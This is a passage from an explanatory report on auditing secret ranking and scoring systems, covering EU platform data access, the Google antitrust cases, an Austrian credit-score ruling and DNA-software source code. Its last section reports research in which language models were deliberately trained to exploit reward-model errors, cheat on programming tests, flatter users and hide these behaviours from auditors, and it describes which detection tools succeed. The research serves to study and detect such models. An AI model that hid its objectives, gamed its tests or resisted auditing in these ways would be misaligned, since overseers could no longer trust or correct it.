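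There is a strong case for giving exploratory researchers broad access, but it conflicts with their duty to request only what is proportionate. Data on every user in a country would include millions of people who never agreed to take part. Botero Arcila and colleagues suggest secure data vaults where researchers could see what types of data are available before choosing, and would let them revise a request as they learn more. This seems a sensible compromise, because an overview of fields and sample records exposes far fewer people than a full copy. They also say that the final regulation dropped a duty to provide an overview of the data. It does require catalogues, but these may be incomplete, so their concern remains valid.

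Auditing what a system is optimised for may require less data than studying polarisation. A table of weights and the changelog for the past two years would fit in a small file. System-level data become important when the criteria are inside a trained model, as in X's current ranking, because the auditor then has to look for their effects.

### What complete data would still miss

Stravato Emes argues that even if platforms cooperated fully, their data would show what a system did but not how it affected people. A log might record that someone watched a series of videos about body image at 11 p.m., but not whether the person had sunk into a harmful spiral or had gone looking for the videos.

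Her example is not entirely convincing, because a good log records whether each video came from a search or a recommendation. But it would not record whether the viewer was distressed or wanted the next video. She proposes collecting short, frequent reports from users about how they feel during the day and comparing these with what the platform showed them. Psychologists and public health researchers already use such methods. The answers would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports and volunteer samples.

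In an audit of objectives, her proposal is most useful for testing a company's claim that its feed serves users. If the company says it ranks for well-being, but people regularly report feeling worse after long sessions, the claim looks doubtful. The reports could not establish what the feed is optimised for, because a feed sincerely built for well-being might still make people feel worse.

### The first requests and the fine on X

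*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month pilot programme that prepared for the new procedure. The programme, supported by the European Research Council, brought researchers together with Commission officials and national coordinators. Some researchers also met platform representatives, who were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them, which would recreate the arrangement Wagner had criticised. Other platforms alluded to legal action against researchers.

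Pierri and colleagues expected the first requests to go slowly even without open resistance. Researchers think in terms of hypotheses, while coordinators and university data protection officers think about legal liability. Platforms have large legal teams and know what data they hold, and universities have neither advantage. Researchers also often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the work of applying for data. The first decisions were due in late February 2026, about 80 working days after applications opened.

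These researchers have an interest in easier access, but they took part in the process, and their account of the platforms' attitude fits the enforcement record. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok partly over access to public data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access.

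The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to data, according to Stravato Emes, who takes this as a sign that Article 40 can be enforced effectively. The fine is good evidence that the Commission will enforce Article 40(12), which covers public data, but not that a coordinator would insist on a request for ranking weights. The Commission's preliminary findings against X, from July 2024, concerned public data, and the procedure for non-public data had been open for only about a month when the fine was issued.

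OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* summarises a guide by the European Digital Media Observatory, which found that platforms rarely deny access outright. More often, according to the guide, they provide data too late, with too many restrictions or in a form that does not allow reliable measurement.

### Secure rooms and remote execution

When data are too sensitive to hand over, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, which is often a computer system that researchers log into remotely. They can analyse the data there but cannot take away a copy. Either the platform or a third party can run the environment. The operator must give each researcher a unique identity, log all access, prevent unauthorised copying and provide enough computing power for the project.

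Remote execution goes further, because researchers do not need to see the real data. They write their analysis as a program and usually test it on invented records with the same structure. The platform's system then runs the program on the real data, checks that the output does not expose individuals or secrets, and returns only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for remote execution and so has an interest in promoting it, calls this "compute-to-data".

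The method could answer questions about weights without revealing them. Suppose a platform stores the candidate videos for each feed, along with the predictions for each video. A researcher could send a program that ranks the candidates for 100,000 randomly chosen teenagers twice, once with the normal weights and once with the weight on viewing time set to zero. The program would return only the share of weight-loss videos among the top 20 in each case. If the share fell from 12 per cent to 4 per cent, the researcher would know that the viewing-time weight had trebled it in those feeds. This comparison would change only one weight, which outsiders could not do on X, but it would not show how users would respond to the new feed.

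The output checks have to cover repeated queries as well as single ones. A researcher who could request the scores of chosen posts one at a time could set up the equations shown earlier and solve for the weights. A platform can limit the number of queries and refuse results that concern too few users or posts, but strict limits can also block legitimate work. The coordinator can consult independent experts on the conditions of access, which may help if the two sides disagree about the limits.

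Remote execution also requires researchers to trust the platform. As in the 2020 studies, when the measurements ran inside Meta's systems, the platform would hold the data and might run the computer. A signed record can show that the researcher's program ran unaltered, but not that the data were complete or that the stored weights were the ones in use that day. If a third party operated the environment, the platform would have less control over the analysis but would still choose which files to send. Researchers could check some of those files against feeds donated by users. If a donated feed contained videos missing from the platform's log for the same user and hour, the researchers would have a specific discrepancy to report to the coordinator.

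## Trade secrets in court: Google's search ranking and an Austrian credit score

If a platform claims under Article 40(5) of the DSA that its ranking weights are a trade secret, the dispute can end up in court. Courts have already had to decide who may examine a secret ranking or scoring rule in competition, data protection and criminal cases. None of the courts discussed here made a company publish its rule, but outsiders still learned a good deal about how some rules worked.

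### How the Commission showed that Google demoted its rivals

In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2021. The Court of Justice did so in September 2024, and no further appeal is possible, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping case* (2025).

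The European Commission's press release on the fine, *Antitrust* (2017), lists the evidence. Officials analysed 5.2 terabytes of real search results, from about 1.7 billion queries. They also had internal documents, traffic and financial data, experiments on how people click, and answers to questionnaires they had sent to several hundred companies.

The demotions came from what the General Court called adjustment algorithms, which lower certain pages in the ordinary results. The best known, Panda, penalised sites for a lack of original content, among other things, and comparison sites were especially exposed to that penalty. Google had applied the algorithms to the great majority of the 361 competing services it identified in its reply to the Commission. In the five countries where the Commission examined the rivals' visibility, it peaked around the start of 2011, dropped suddenly after Google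 launched Panda, and never recovered. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four.

Google's own service had many of the same characteristics, but Google did not apply Panda to it. Google usually showed the service in a box with pictures and prices, above or level with the first ordinary result.

The Commission objected to Google exempting its own service from its ranking criteria, not to the criteria as such. It therefore had to establish which sites Panda applied to, but not how Panda calculated a penalty. This approach could help in other audits, because an auditor can often prove that a rule has an exemption without knowing any of the weights.

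Project DISCO's *The Google Shopping Decision* objected that there was no evidence of "a deliberate, targeted demotion of individual competitors". Project DISCO belongs to a trade association that supported Google in court. Its objection is fair on that narrow point, since Panda demoted a type of site rather than named companies, but Google still chose to exempt its own shopping service.

The evidence on Google's objective came from its own documents. Before the change, its shopping service was losing nearly 20 per cent of its traffic a year, and Google wrote in an internal document from 2006 that the service "simply doesn't work". According to a later email, the prominent placement was meant to "dramatically increase traffic". Google told the court it had wanted to improve its results for users. It could have wanted both, and the Commission did not have to decide between the two aims, because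 EU law prohibits the abuse of a dominant position whether or not the company is at fault.

### Separating position from relevance

The Commission also had to show that a lower position reduces the number of visitors to a site. The ten results on the first page received about 95 per cent of clicks on ordinary results, and the top result alone received about 35 per cent. The first result on page two received about 1 per cent. These figures alone are weak evidence that position affects clicks, because search engines are designed to put the best result first, and people may click on it because it is the best.

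To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to move a result without changing it. According to the Commission, moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. A result with 35 per cent of clicks would drop to about 17 per cent, even though its relevance hadn't changed.

Google drew a different conclusion from an experiment in which Microsoft swapped highly relevant results with less relevant ones near the top of the page on its search engine, Bing. Google said that users noticed at once and that Microsoft had to stop after a week. The General Court accepted that people clicked on Google's shopping results mainly because they expected them to be useful. But it found that they would have clicked less often if Google had not placed those results so prominently, and it cited Google's own view that moving the shopping box down the page significantly affected clicks.

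Google supplied the data on traffic to its own service, and neither side disputed their accuracy, but the two sides drew opposite conclusions. By the Commission's count, monthly clicks in the UK from Google's results to rival services fell from about 25 million to 5 million between 2008 and 2016, while clicks to Google's service rose from zero to about 350 million. The Commission included clicks on shopping advertisements that took people straight to a shop. Google counted only clicks that led to its specialised shopping page, and by that measure it sent several times more traffic to its rivals than to itself. The court preferred the Commission's count because it regarded the advertisements as part of Google's comparison service. An auditor who obtains complete and accurate data from a company may face the same argument over what to count.

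Those who joined the case on the Commission's side included several of Google's rivals, two German publishers' associations and a European consumer organisation. Google and the Commission asked the court to keep parts of the file from them, so they first received edited versions. Foundem, a rival comparison service, used its right to object to contest some of Google's requests. In April 2019 a judge granted some of the requests and refused others, so Foundem received information that Google had claimed as confidential and used it to add to its arguments. Shortly before the hearing in February 2020, Google and the Commission agreed to disclose more material to the other parties and the public.

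### What Google staff said under oath about clicks

*United States v. Google* concerned the payments Google made to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Clicks became important in the case because the government argued that the payments brought Google more users, whose clicks improved its ranking of search results in ways that smaller rivals could not match.

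Google's staff therefore had to explain how the company uses clicks. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified in October 2023 about Navboost, a system that uses records of what people clicked on after earlier searches to help choose results. Judge Mehta noted in his 2024 opinion that Google trained Navboost on 13 months of user data, and that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much. A Google engineer wrote in a 2016 presentation to staff, later a trial exhibit, that the company had little direct understanding of documents and so watched how people reacted to them.

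This does not establish that Google ranks pages to maximise clicks, because a search engine can use past clicks as a proxy for relevance and still judge its changes by another measure. Nayak also described a score, based on human raters' judgements, that Google uses to assess the quality of its results. If Google mainly uses that score to decide which changes to keep, its launch metric is closer to rated usefulness than to clicks. The search results that the Commission analysed in the Shopping case recorded only what Google displayed, so they could not have revealed how it chose between versions of its ranking.

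The lawyers who questioned these witnesses had seen far more than the public had. In US litigation, a company hands over confidential material under a protective order, which limits who may read it and how they may use it. These orders commonly allow the other side's outside lawyers and experts to read the most sensitive documents, but not a competitor's ordinary staff.

A court can separately seal evidence that a party uses in court, which keeps it from the public. Judge Mehta closed the courtroom for parts of the 2023 trial, and the Justice Department temporarily took exhibits off its website after Google objected. News organisations, including the New York Times, asked for more access. The public learned that Navboost exists and how much data it uses, but not how heavily Google weights it relative to other ranking signals.

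### What the US court ordered Google to share

Judge Mehta decided on remedies on 2 September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he rejected the government's proposals to make Google sell its Chrome browser immediately and its Android operating system under certain conditions. He ordered Google to share some data with "Qualified Competitors", companies that can show they will use it to compete with Google.

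The table draws on the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case*, and Mondaq's summary, *Antitrust remedies in United States v. Google*. The row on page quality relies on Hougen's *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

| Data | Must Google share it? |
|---|---|
| Parts of the search index, with limited metadata about pages | Yes, at marginal cost |
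| Certain data on how users interact with results | Yes, at marginal cost |
| Google's ranking of the quality of individual pages | No |
| Advertising data | No |

A competitor can train its own ranking on records of past clicks, but cannot learn from them how Google combines clicks with other signals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute complained that the judge had cut the government's data proposals so much that they might not work.

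An auditor could also use the same records to look for kinds of page that Google shows less often than users' behaviour would suggest. But the order is for competitors, and in a brief on the terms of the final judgment, Google (2025) argued that recipients should use the data only for the purposes the court intended. Terms that narrow would probably rule out an audit.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. In late May, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), Google still did not have to supply any data, because a five-member technical committee had not yet set the licence terms or privacy safeguards. Google has appealed the whole ruling and wants AI companies such as OpenAI denied the data in any case. The Justice Department and the states asked the appeals court to consider banning Google's payments for default status (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search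 Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). Google filed its last brief in October 2026, and both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### A search ranking case that needed fewer secrets

The EU has since made it easier to prove a case like Google Shopping. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids the largest "gatekeeper" companies to rank their own services more favourably than others' similar services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search had broken this rule since March 2024. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the decision covers nine services, from product listings and flights to browser games. The Commission fined Google €460 million and gave it 60 days to comply. The decision does not cover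 AI Overviews, the generated summaries in search results.

Under the DMA, ranking includes every form of relative prominence, such as how often Google shows a service, how much space it gets, and whether it has pictures or buttons. Anyone can see much of this on the results page. The Commission also does not have to show that the treatment harmed competitors, so it did not need to repeat the long dispute over traffic in the Shopping case.

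It still needed some facts from the company, so it sent Google's parent, Alphabet, four requests for information. The decision describes, for example, an internal list that a comparison service must be on before it can appear in certain enhanced results. A researcher could observe that a service never appeared there, but would have to guess why.

*The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported that Google was considering an appeal. By late September, Google had appealed against separate DMA orders, one of which requires it to share search data with rivals. Google said sharing the data would expose people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It already had a programme for sharing such data, but only one company had taken a licence,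 according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*.

### The Austrian credit score

The Google cases were about companies and markets. An individual has much less power to obtain evidence, but EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK was puzzled because her credit score was good. She complained to the data protection authority, and a court ordered the agency to explain how it had profiled her. The agency invoked trade secrecy and gave her little information. The dispute reached the Court of Justice while the City of Vienna was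 handling enforcement of the order.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

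The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. Just handing over an algorithm does not meet it, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

An invented score illustrates the difference:

score = 500 + 2 × age + 30 × years at current address − 100 × unpaid bills

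The operator requires 650 points. An applicant is 35, has lived at her address for one year and has no unpaid bills, so she scores 500 + 70 + 30 = 600. Real formulas may have hundreds of terms, and few applicants could work out from such a formula why they had failed. But any applicant can understand that she would have passed, with 660 points, if she had lived at the same address for three years. If she has in fact lived there for five years, she can now show that the agency's data are wrong.

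This explanation also reveals little of the formula. A competitor who read it would learn that a longer stay at an address raises the score, but not how much age or an unpaid bill affects it. But if hundreds of applicants pooled their explanations, they could begin to estimate the weights.

An auditor could not tell from the explanation given to the applicant whether the formula treats young people unfairly, or whether the agency built it to predict unpaid phone bills or something else. To find out, the auditor would want the complete formula, which the court considered unhelpful to CK, and the data used to build it.

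### Who decides whether a secret is a secret

The ECJ ruled that a company claiming its method is a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria did, must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had allowed companies to refuse access as a general rule when it would endanger a trade secret, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that this is incompatible with EU law.

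The ruling takes the decision about disclosure away from the company, which has the most to gain from secrecy. It also creates work for authorities, which may have to assess a statistical model to decide one person's request. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further disputes about when companies must submit such information and how the authority should handle it.

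In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several changes to the GDPR, one of which would let companies refuse more access requests as abusive. It did not propose removing the right to meaningful information about an automated decision.

### Source code in a murder case

Defendants in US criminal cases have sometimes obtained more than an explanation. Corey Pickett and an alleged accomplice were charged in New Jersey with firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a 10-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reported that DNA from two guns and a ski mask did not meet the criteria for traditional analysis. Prosecutors had the samples analysed with TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a complex sample points to a particular person. The analysis linked Pickett to one gun and the mask.

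His lawyers asked to see the program's source code. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, testified that the code was a trade secret. The company offered an inspection, but on terms that the defence expert considered unworkable. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett* lists his objections:

- He could not compile or run the code.
- He could not document the inspection adequately.
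- He could not consult other experts by email, although he would need advice on biology and statistics.
- He would automatically be liable for any breach of confidentiality.

The trial judge refused the defence's request. In February 2021 an appeals court reversed the decision and held that an independent expert could examine the code under a protective order before the hearing on whether the DNA evidence was admissible. Judge Fasciale wrote that software "is not immune from error", as quoted in Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Courts in other states had protected the code. But in 2008 New Jersey's supreme court had required a breathalyser maker to disclose its code, according to MDMC's *New Jersey Appellate Division Compels Discovery of Source Code*.

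Pickett's expert could therefore look for mistakes himself, whereas CK had to rely on an authority or court to examine the agency's method. This is partly because Pickett had more at stake. He was a criminal defendant, and the US Constitution guarantees defendants a meaningful opportunity to present a complete defence, while CK had been refused a phone contract. Someone whose feed a platform has ranked badly would be closer to CK's position but have an even weaker claim, because the ranking of a feed rarely leads to anything as definite as a refused contract.

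### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Companies most often argue that disclosure would let others copy their work. This is a good reason not to publish source code, because publication permanently destroys a trade secret, but a weaker reason to refuse access to an expert who signs a protective order, examines the code on the company's premises and leaves without a copy. The expert will remember some of the code, so a judge may want to exclude people who work for competitors. Google can make this argument more convincingly against the US remedies, which give its competitors data to help them compete. It complained in its appeal that AI companies had no need to "free-ride on Google's success".

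Companies that run search engines and social networks also worry about manipulation. If Google published exactly how Panda measured original content, owners of worthless sites could write just enough of it to pass. An expert who is bound to secrecy and has no site to promote poses little risk of this. The expert's published conclusions might still help spammers slightly, since anyone who learns that clicks affect ranking has a reason to buy fake ones. But spammers would gain far more from the details of how Google detects fake clicks, which the expert could leave out. X similarly published its weights but not its systems for detecting rule-breaking posts.

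Google objects to sharing search histories on security and privacy grounds. This objection deserves more weight than the others, because searches can reveal an illness or a pregnancy, and a few unusual searches may identify someone even without a name attached. But it does not apply to a ranking rule, which contains no search histories. When an audit does require them, an expert can examine them in a secure room. The Commission used such a room in the DMA case to protect other companies' information, and let Alphabet's advisers examine confidential evidence there for about two weeks in 2025.

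None of these arguments justifies every restriction a company might put on an expert. The ban on running TrueAllele's code, for example, would have done little to prevent copying, since the expert could have run it on a computer kept on the company's premises. But the ban would have made the review much less useful, because some errors appear only when a program runs. A judge or regulator who allows a review therefore has to check its conditions as carefully as the claim of secrecy.

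### When nobody else can repeat the review

Even a well-run confidential review is harder to check than an audit of public code. Anyone who doubts Bekavac and Mayer's audit of X can download the same code and trace the same steps. If an expert bound by confidentiality overlooks an error in TrueAllele, other scientists can't find it by repeating the work. The company's own expert may catch a false accusation but has no reason to look for faults that the first expert missed.

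The results are also hard to reuse in other cases. Pickett's lawyers proposed an order requiring the expert to keep the material confidential and use it only for limited purposes. If an order covers only one case, an expert who finds a serious error might be unable to warn another defendant facing evidence from the same program. That defendant would have to make a new request for the code, and a court in another state might refuse it. Meanwhile, the company could correct the error in a new version without telling the people affected by the old one.

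Redactions cause a milder form of the problem. In the published DMA decision on search data, the Commission removed the number of companies that had applied for Google's existing programme but left in the number that had taken a licence, which was one. Readers therefore cannot tell whether few companies applied or many applied and then gave up. The second would be stronger evidence that Google's terms were the obstacle.

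Courts could reduce these losses without publishing the code. They could let the expert publish the tests and their results, and require the company to keep the version the expert examined. They could also let experts in later cases read the full report under the same duty of confidentiality, so they could check the first expert's work instead of starting again.

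## Language models trained to have a hidden objective

An audit of a commercial feed, like a confidential review of source code, is hard to check, because outsiders have no certain record of what the company optimised the feed for. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, avoid this problem by training a model to have an objective they have chosen. They give the model to auditors without disclosing the objective, then compare the auditors' conclusion with the real objective. They can also vary the auditors' access and count how often each kind leads to the right answer.

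Researchers call this an auditing game. The planted goal is a hidden objective, meaning that the model does not disclose it when asked.

### A model trained to exploit errors in its reward

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The work came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The planted objective is based on a standard step in training chatbots. Companies often train a separate model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers using people's judgements about which answers are better. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, as watch time was on YouTube. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, the chatbot will learn to give more answers of that kind.

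Marks and colleagues first trained their model on documents that described errors of this sort. They then rewarded it for exploiting some errors but not others. The model exploited the unrewarded ones too, which is the best reason to say it had an objective, since rewards alone could explain a set of separate habits but not habits that nobody had rewarded. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a later post about a game with the same objective, the model had dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

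Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth did not; it could only send the model questions and read its answers, without access to the model's weights (its parameters, not the multipliers in a ranking score) or training data.

An auditor in the fourth team's position could notice the chocolate and the requests for tips, but these have no obvious connection. They might come from strange recipes in the training data, or from several unrelated faults. The documents connected them by describing reward models as favouring all these behaviours, but the model could answer any question about baking without mentioning that. The other teams could look for the connection in the documents themselves or in the model's internal activity.

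The result is evidence against relying on black-box access, but only one team worked without the weights and data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The comparison also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because that team lacked both.

### Three ways to look for an objective

Behavioural probing is the black-box approach. Besides asking questions, an auditor can prefill the model's answer, which means writing its first words, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, reasoning that a model trained to keep a secret in its own answers may still reveal it in text it writes as someone else.

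Auditors can search the training data to find what a model learned from. A company's training data are far too large to read, so auditors use semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An auditor puzzled by the chocolate could search for reasons to add it to a recipe and find a document about errors in reward models. This works especially well for a planted objective, because the researchers wrote documents that spell it out. A company that gives a chatbot an unintended objective will rarely have described that objective in the training data.

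Sparse autoencoders are a method for examining the model's internal activity. As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Single numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time:

activation ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

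Each d is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this word. Training penalises the autoencoder both for rebuilding the activation badly and for using many features, so nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers, or another language model, then name a feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest. If those passages are all about cooking, the feature probably represents cooking.

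The auditor still has to choose which features to look at. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by average strength multiplied by log(1/frequency), where frequency is the share of all words at which the feature is active. This keeps common features, such as those for punctuation, from filling the list. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 2 that is active at one word in ten scores 2 × 2.3 = 4.6, while a feature of strength 1 that is active at one word in 10,000 scores 9.2.

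The successful teams in the Marks game used all three approaches. A human team cannot play again once it has learned the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play the game many times to learn which tools mattered. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, reports that interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and semantic search were the key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour.

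A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game.

### Explanations in ordinary language

Auditors would need less from the company if they could use interpretability instead of the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that comes closer to this. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the explanation alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the explanation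 has to carry most of the information. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

Without the training data, agents with this tool solved the Marks game in only 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other interpretability tools.

The explanations also contain errors. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might include a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found that the claims usually have the right theme even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring words. An auditor can therefore use the explanations to decide what to investigate, but should not quote one as proof.

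### AuditBench

An auditing method that works on one planted objective may fail on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear rarely. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They also trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of training the model to hide it gives four models per behaviour.

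The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it could hold ordinary conversations with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 896 runs per set-up. The table shows some of the results.

| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
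| Writing the user's side, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools are black-box methods in which a second language model writes many varied prompts for the agent. Without the second model, they were no better than conversation. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average.

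The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any one of the ten predictions the agent made at the end was right. The percentages therefore measure how often the true behaviour was among those ten. An auditor who sent a regulator ten suspicions, nine of them false, would have a weak case.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but in only 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools gave worse results than conversation alone. How well an audit method appears to work could therefore depend heavily on which models its developers tested it on.

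### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. According to their summary of the work, they ran the tool on a model and had a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

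Agents often left a good tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs where an agent could have the model continue plain text, it never did. When agents used prefilling, they often started the model's response with words it would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also produced false leads. Models adjusted towards honesty often claimed to have faults they did not have, and agents spent time investigating these claims. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Agents that read the reports tested the model about a third as often as other agents, and half of them pursued ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised.

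Finally, agents failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which pointed almost directly to this behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

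In other cases the evidence was enough to identify the hidden objective. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed particular laws. Agents limited to conversation found this in one run out of 16. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and regulation, found it in eight, and those using prefilling with generated prompts found it in 15.

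Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent might make better use of the evidence. For now, to reach a finding, a regulator that obtains a model's weights also needs investigators who know how to analyse them.

### Which access auditors need

The most successful tools in AuditBench were black-box ones, which seems to contradict the Marks game. Cywiński and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Prefilling the model's reply and having it write the user's side of the conversation uncovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of their three settings. Sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can decline a direct question about its secret without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it. *Reward Hacking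 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that automated prefilling often does better than agents that study a model's internals.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The AuditBench agents had no tool for searching training data, which was important to success in the Marks game, so the benchmark did not test the value of that access. "Black-box" access also includes methods that customers usually can't use. Cywiński and colleagues count continuing a half-written user message as black-box access, but describe it as a non-standard option. An auditor with an ordinary chat window could not use the methods that performed best in AuditBench.

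Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Together, the games suggest an order in which to ask for access. Full control over the input, including the user's side of the conversation and the start of the model's answer, comes first because it is easy for the company to provide and exposes no parameters. Training data come next, because auditors can use them both to find a behaviour and to explain it. Weights come last, because they mainly help auditors form hypotheses to test by other means and are the hardest to share without exposing trade secrets. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release.

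The survey also describes IR³, a method that uses only a chatbot's answers. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward that training seems to have instilled, then uses a sparse autoencoder to split that reward into features an auditor can name. IR³ is the closest counterpart to working out a feed's weights from its rankings, and it has the same old difficulty that quite different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

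### Are planted objectives too easy to find?

All these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually with a fairly small amount of extra training on one subject. Such training may leave traces that ordinary training does not.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models that had received narrow extra training with their versions from before that training. They gave both versions of each model the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text, subtracted one version's activations from the other's at the first few words, and averaged the results. When translated into words, the average difference often revealed the subject of the extra training, with terms such as "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. An agent given this information identified the general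 subject for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for the best agent limited to conversation, even with 50 questions.

The traces largely disappeared when the training was more varied. Ordinary chat training left few or none. When the researchers mixed the narrow material with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the objective. A commercial chatbot is trained on an enormous variety of material, so an auditor who relied on this method could easily miss a hidden objective and wrongly conclude that the model had none.

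In the first draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box methods were unrealistically effective on one set of models. When they retrained those models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material, the methods became less effective. They acknowledge that a secret acquired through a company's full training process might be spread more widely through a model's activations and so be harder to find.

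The researchers do not claim to have solved this. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated material as possible, and remain optimistic about planted models if the tests become harder. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which kind of planted model best resembles a future commercial one, so developers of audit tools should test them on many kinds. Anthropic also accepts that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but says they let researchers measure what an audit missed. These are good reasons to keep running the games, but they do not justify telling a regulator that an audit would catch 58 per cent of the hidden behaviours in a commercial chatbot.

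### Auditors who know that something is there

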